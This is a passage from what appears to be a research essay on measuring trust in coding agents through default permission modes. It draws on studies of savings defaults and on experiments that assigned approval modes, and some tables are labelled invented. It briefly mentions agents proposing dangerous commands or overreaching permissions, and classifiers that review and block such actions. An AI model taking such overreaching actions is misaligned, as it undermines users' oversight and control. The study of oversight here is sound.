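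A default can also change the trust that researchers want to measure. After six months, Blumenstock and colleagues ended the financial incentives at Roshan and asked every employee to decide whether to continue saving. Overall, 45 percent continued, including roughly 50 percent of those who had originally saved by default and 40 percent of the others. Two years later, the default group still had larger balances. If programmers who started in auto mode report more trust after six months, the default may have helped to create it. Asking both groups about trust on the first day and again later would distinguish the trust they started with from the trust they gained by using the preset mode.

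### Requiring a choice

Another method is to remove the default and require an active choice. A setup screen would show Manual and auto mode with neither selected, and the program would continue only after the user picks one.

Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large American financial company that had unintentionally required new employees to make an active choice about joining its 401(k) plan. Until November 1997, they had 30 days to hand in a form saying whether they wanted to join. The company then replaced the form with a telephone line, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan. Initial enrollment was 28 percentage points higher with the form. Three months after being hired, employees who had to choose had a pattern of saving that would have taken 30 months to develop under the telephone system.

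This was a natural experiment comparing people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with people hired in the same months of 1998. The company made other changes along with the form, such as adding loans and new investment funds. Carroll and colleagues believe these changes made the plan more attractive to the later group, so the true effect of active choice may be larger than 28 points. But they could not separate the effect of having to choose from the effect of using paper instead of a telephone.

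The company also had a hidden default. About 5 percent of new employees never returned the form, and the company treated them as having declined. A coding agent would need a similar fallback for users who close the setup screen and for sessions that a script starts with nobody there to answer.

Carroll and colleagues warn that active choice forces people to make a time-consuming decision they may not be qualified to make. A programmer installing an agent for the first time has never seen it make a mistake or catch one, so their choice would mostly reflect its reputation. Someone impatient to start may click whichever option is closer, so the order of the options acts much like a default. Showing the options in random order would reveal how often this happens.

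The company could ask again after, say, 20 sessions, when users know the agent better. But by then their answers would partly depend on the mode they had been using, as happened with savings at Roshan and with search engines in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

A single answer may also misrepresent what a programmer wants. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up. The survey also suggested that the same programmer may want strict oversight of some files and light oversight of others. If a screen offered only Manual and auto mode, many of these people would want neither. The sample is too small to show how common such preferences are.

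Hedwig, a coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, learns when to check in from the developer's approvals, denials and corrections. In a test with simulated developers, Hedwig recorded a preference for fewer check-ins when the approval rate was at least 90 percent. A Claude Code user with an average approval rate, whether 93 or 97 percent, would meet that threshold. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so inferring preferences from approvals cannot replace asking developers, although asking has its own problems.

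### Paying people to leave the default

In the Roshan experiment, Blumenstock and colleagues also randomly assigned employees to receive an extra $50, $25 or nothing for every $100 they saved. Presetting the contribution raised participation by about as much as the $50 match did.

A company could price an agent's default in a similar way. It might start new accounts in auto mode and offer randomly chosen users different amounts of credit for working in Manual mode for a month. The following figures are invented:

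| Default | Credit for using Manual mode | Share using Manual mode |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | None | 15% |
| Auto mode | $5 | 40% |
| Auto mode | $20 | 70% |
| Manual mode | None | 70% |

In this example, changing the default to Manual has the same effect as paying users $20 a month. If 50 cents a month had been enough to produce that effect, most users who kept the default would have had little reason to prefer either mode, so the mode they used would be weak evidence of their trust in the agent.

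A high price is harder to interpret. The heavy user described earlier spends an hour a week answering 600 prompts at 6 seconds each. That user might refuse $20 to use Manual mode for a month because the money isn't worth four hours of clicking, even if they trust the agent no more than others do. Researchers should therefore compare people who would face similar numbers of prompts. They should also exclude developers whose employers pay for the agent, since credit may be worth nothing to them.

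An offer of money also reminds people that the setting exists. To separate the two effects, another group should receive the same message without the money. At Roshan, text messages and surveys meant to draw attention to the account didn't lead to significant switching. The only intervention that did was a financial consultation, and the part most closely linked to switching was help in calculating how much employees would save at different rates. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that people kept the default mainly because thinking through the alternatives was hard and easy to put off. Among search engine users, inattention was much more important. Nobody knows which explanation fits agent users better, and the reminder-only group would help answer that.

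### What two defaults reveal about preferences

Random assignment produces two figures. One is *m*, the share of users who pick auto mode when Manual is the default. The other is *a*, the share who keep auto mode when it is the default. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out what such figures can reveal about people's preferences. Their method makes four assumptions:

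- The default doesn't change which mode a person would prefer to end up with.
- The two groups are alike.
- Anyone who would choose the same mode under both defaults prefers that mode.
- Nobody picks against the preset out of contrariness, choosing auto mode only when Manual is preset and Manual only when auto mode is.

Suppose *m* is 30 percent and *a* is 85 percent. There are then three kinds of user:

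| Kind of user | Manual preset | Auto mode preset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers auto mode | Auto mode | Auto mode | 30% |
| Prefers Manual | Manual | Manual | 15% |
| Default-follower | Manual | Auto mode | 55% |

The 30 percent who switch to auto mode when Manual is preset would also keep it if it were preset. The 15 percent who leave auto mode would likewise keep Manual. The rest, *a* − *m* = 55 percent, are default-followers. Among the 45 percent who choose consistently, the share who prefer auto mode is

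$$\frac{m}{m + (1 - a)} = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.15} = \frac{2}{3}$$

These calculations give the size of each group but don't identify its members. A programmer who keeps a preset auto mode might prefer that mode or might be following the default.

The followers use auto mode under one default and Manual under the other, so neither choice is evidence of what they want. The share of all users who prefer auto mode could be anywhere from 30 percent, if none of the followers prefer it, to 85 percent, if all of them do. The experiment therefore can't show whether most users prefer auto mode, even though it measures the default effect precisely.

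Followers may have different preferences from everyone else, so the share of all users who prefer auto mode may not be two thirds. Goldin and Reck found reason to suspect such a difference when they applied their method to the company that Madrian and Shea had studied. In their sample, 49.1 percent of employees enrolled in the pension plan when they had to opt in, and 85.9 percent were enrolled when they had to opt out, so 63.2 percent chose consistently. Of those, 77.7 percent preferred to be enrolled. But in demographic groups where fewer people chose consistently, the consistent choosers were less likely to prefer enrollment.

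Goldin and Reck estimated the pension followers' preferences under two further assumptions. If followers had the same preferences as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race, 70.9 percent of them preferred enrollment. If people overrode the default only when they had enough at stake, the estimate was 56.1 percent. The enrollment figures don't show which assumption is right.

The switching rule described earlier suggests that agent users who follow the default may also differ from those who don't. Among users who get 60 prompts a week, a trusting user would gain 50 minutes from auto mode over ten weeks, more than the 20 minutes it takes to switch. A wary user would lose only 10 minutes from auto mode, so they would keep whichever mode was preset. Here the consistent choosers all trust the agent and the followers are all wary, so assuming that both groups have the same preferences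 would overstate the preference for auto mode.

Making it easier to switch can reveal what some followers prefer. Suppose the company randomly gives half of each group a one-click switch on the start screen. With the switch, 40 percent choose auto mode when Manual is preset, and 65 percent keep auto mode when it is preset. The share of followers falls from 55 to 25 percent, so another 30 percent of users now choose the same mode whichever one is preset. These users consist of 10 percent of all users who choose auto mode and 20 percent who choose Manual, so only a third of them prefer auto mode. The possible share of all users who prefer auto mode narrows from between 30 and 85 percent to between 40 and 65 percent. This method works only if the button makes switching easier without making either mode more appealing.

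Asking a third group to choose a mode without a default could show how many of the followers prefer auto mode. If 50 percent of that group pick auto mode, and their choices reflect their true preferences, then 20 of the 55 percentage points of followers, or 36 percent of them, prefer auto mode. This estimate is less reliable if the group includes many people who have never used either mode, because their choices may be poor evidence of what they prefer.

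The estimates also depend on the assumption about contrariness. Some programmers might leave any preset because they suspect it serves the company. If 5 percent of users were contrarians of this kind, the same observed figures of 30 and 85 percent would imply that 25 percent always choose auto mode, 10 percent always choose Manual and 60 percent are followers. The 55-point gap would equal the followers minus the contrarians, and about 71 percent of consistent choosers would prefer auto mode instead of 67 percent. If the number of contrarians is unknown, the share of all users who prefer auto mode could be anywhere from 15 to 100 percent.

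### Measuring trust and reliability directly

People can prefer a mode for reasons other than trust, so even a perfect measure of their preference would not measure trust. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A developer who can undo everything the agent does might prefer auto mode even if they don't expect the agent to be reliable. Researchers therefore have to ask about trust separately, for example by having users estimate how many of the agent's next 100 commands will do something they didn't want.

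Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, measured trust separately, using a survey after an experiment with 450 people. In the experiment, an agent wrote messages on each participant's behalf in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. The researchers randomly assigned the agent one of three levels of autonomy. Depending on the level, participants had to approve every message, had to approve only messages in which the system detected potentially sensitive information, or could only watch. They also varied how much personal information the agent could use.

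Reported trust did not differ significantly between participants with the fully autonomous agent and those who approved every message, but it was higher among those whose agent asked only about sensitive messages. Counting approvals would have missed this pattern, because the number of approvals falls steadily as autonomy rises. People whose agent asked selectively were also better at spotting privacy leaks than those who approved everything. The sessions were short and involved chat messages, so the result may not apply to programmers who use an agent every day. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that trust was equal at the two extremes.

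To measure reliability, researchers need to compare outcomes on similar tasks under each mode. They could collect several hundred programming tasks with hidden tests, randomly assign a mode to each attempt, and record how many tasks succeed and how many harmful actions the agent takes. Ordinary usage data can't replace this, because people bring different work to different modes. Anthropic uses a model to sort its staff's sessions into four levels of complexity and judge whether each task succeeded. Publishing these success rates for each mode would be a useful start, although staff still chose their own modes and tasks.

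An experiment should also separate the agent's reliability from that of whoever reviews its actions. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode's classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did, so the same agent could do much less harm in auto mode without being any more reliable. Researchers should therefore count both the dangerous actions the agent proposes and those it carries out.

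A comparison of modes should also measure how often review blocks legitimate actions. Hossain and colleagues reported approvals of both legitimate and unsafe requests, because an interface could prevent every unsafe action by making people reject everything. Similarly, a mode that blocks all dangerous commands but also stops half the useful work may be safe, but few people would call it reliable.

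### Experiments that assigned approval modes

Yan's experiment with 113 people, which Salerno and colleagues cite, is the closest to a test of permission modes. Yan measured several outcomes in each of the three groups described earlier:

| | Every action prompted | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
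| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they often said yes. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control, so a survey measuring only that would have missed the difference in how much overreach they blocked.

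The group with a reviewing model got fewer prompts than the group that approved everything, and completed about as many of the required actions (97 percent versus 94 percent). This doesn't show how reliable automated review would be in practice, because the model had made its decisions before the study began and none of them wrongly let an overreach action through.

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. An analysis of only the original random sample gave a similar result, though just 16 people in it had written rules. The experiment also simulated only a single day, and mistakes had no real consequences.

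In Yan's experiment, as in the one by Zhang and colleagues, participants had to use the mode they were given. This is a good way to find out what a mode does, but it can't measure a default effect because nobody could switch. The results also average over all participants, including those who would have switched immediately in a real product, whereas a default affects only the people who keep it.

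No known experiment has randomly assigned an agent's default mode and left people free to change it. The pension and savings studies show that defaults can have a large effect, and the search engine experiment shows that they can affect software users too. The size of the effect for coding agents is still unknown. Companies that make agents could run the experiment on new accounts, and they already record much of the data they would need to analyse it.

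### What usage reports should state about defaults

Until someone runs such an experiment, published usage figures would be much easier to interpret if reports included a few more facts, starting with which default was in force. Anthropic's February report could state this in one sentence, but since the 2026 changes the default has differed by date, plan and program version. A report that combines sessions from several defaults should give the share that started under each.

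Reports should also state how many people chose their mode. A company might write, for example, that auto mode was the default all month and that active users fell into these groups:

| How the user got their mode | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Saved auto mode in their own settings | 10% |
| Switched to Manual | 12% |
| Never changed the preset | 60% |
| Employer set the mode | 18% |

These invented figures don't show that more people prefer Manual than prefer auto mode, because people who like auto mode have no need to save it when it is the default. Most of them would be in the group that never changed the preset, along with people who don't know the setting exists. To produce such a table, Anthropic would need more detailed records than Claude Code's "config" label provides. A saved setting should count as a choice only if the user knowingly made it, which would exclude switches caused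 by a pre-ticked box the user didn't notice.

Reports should give turn duration, approval rates and interruptions for each of these groups, and say whether the averages are over people or sessions. Comparing the groups would help readers explain a change over time, though it wouldn't reveal the effect of a mode. For example, if the overall average turn gets longer in the month when the default changes, but stays the same among people who had already chosen a mode, the new default is a more likely cause than a better model.
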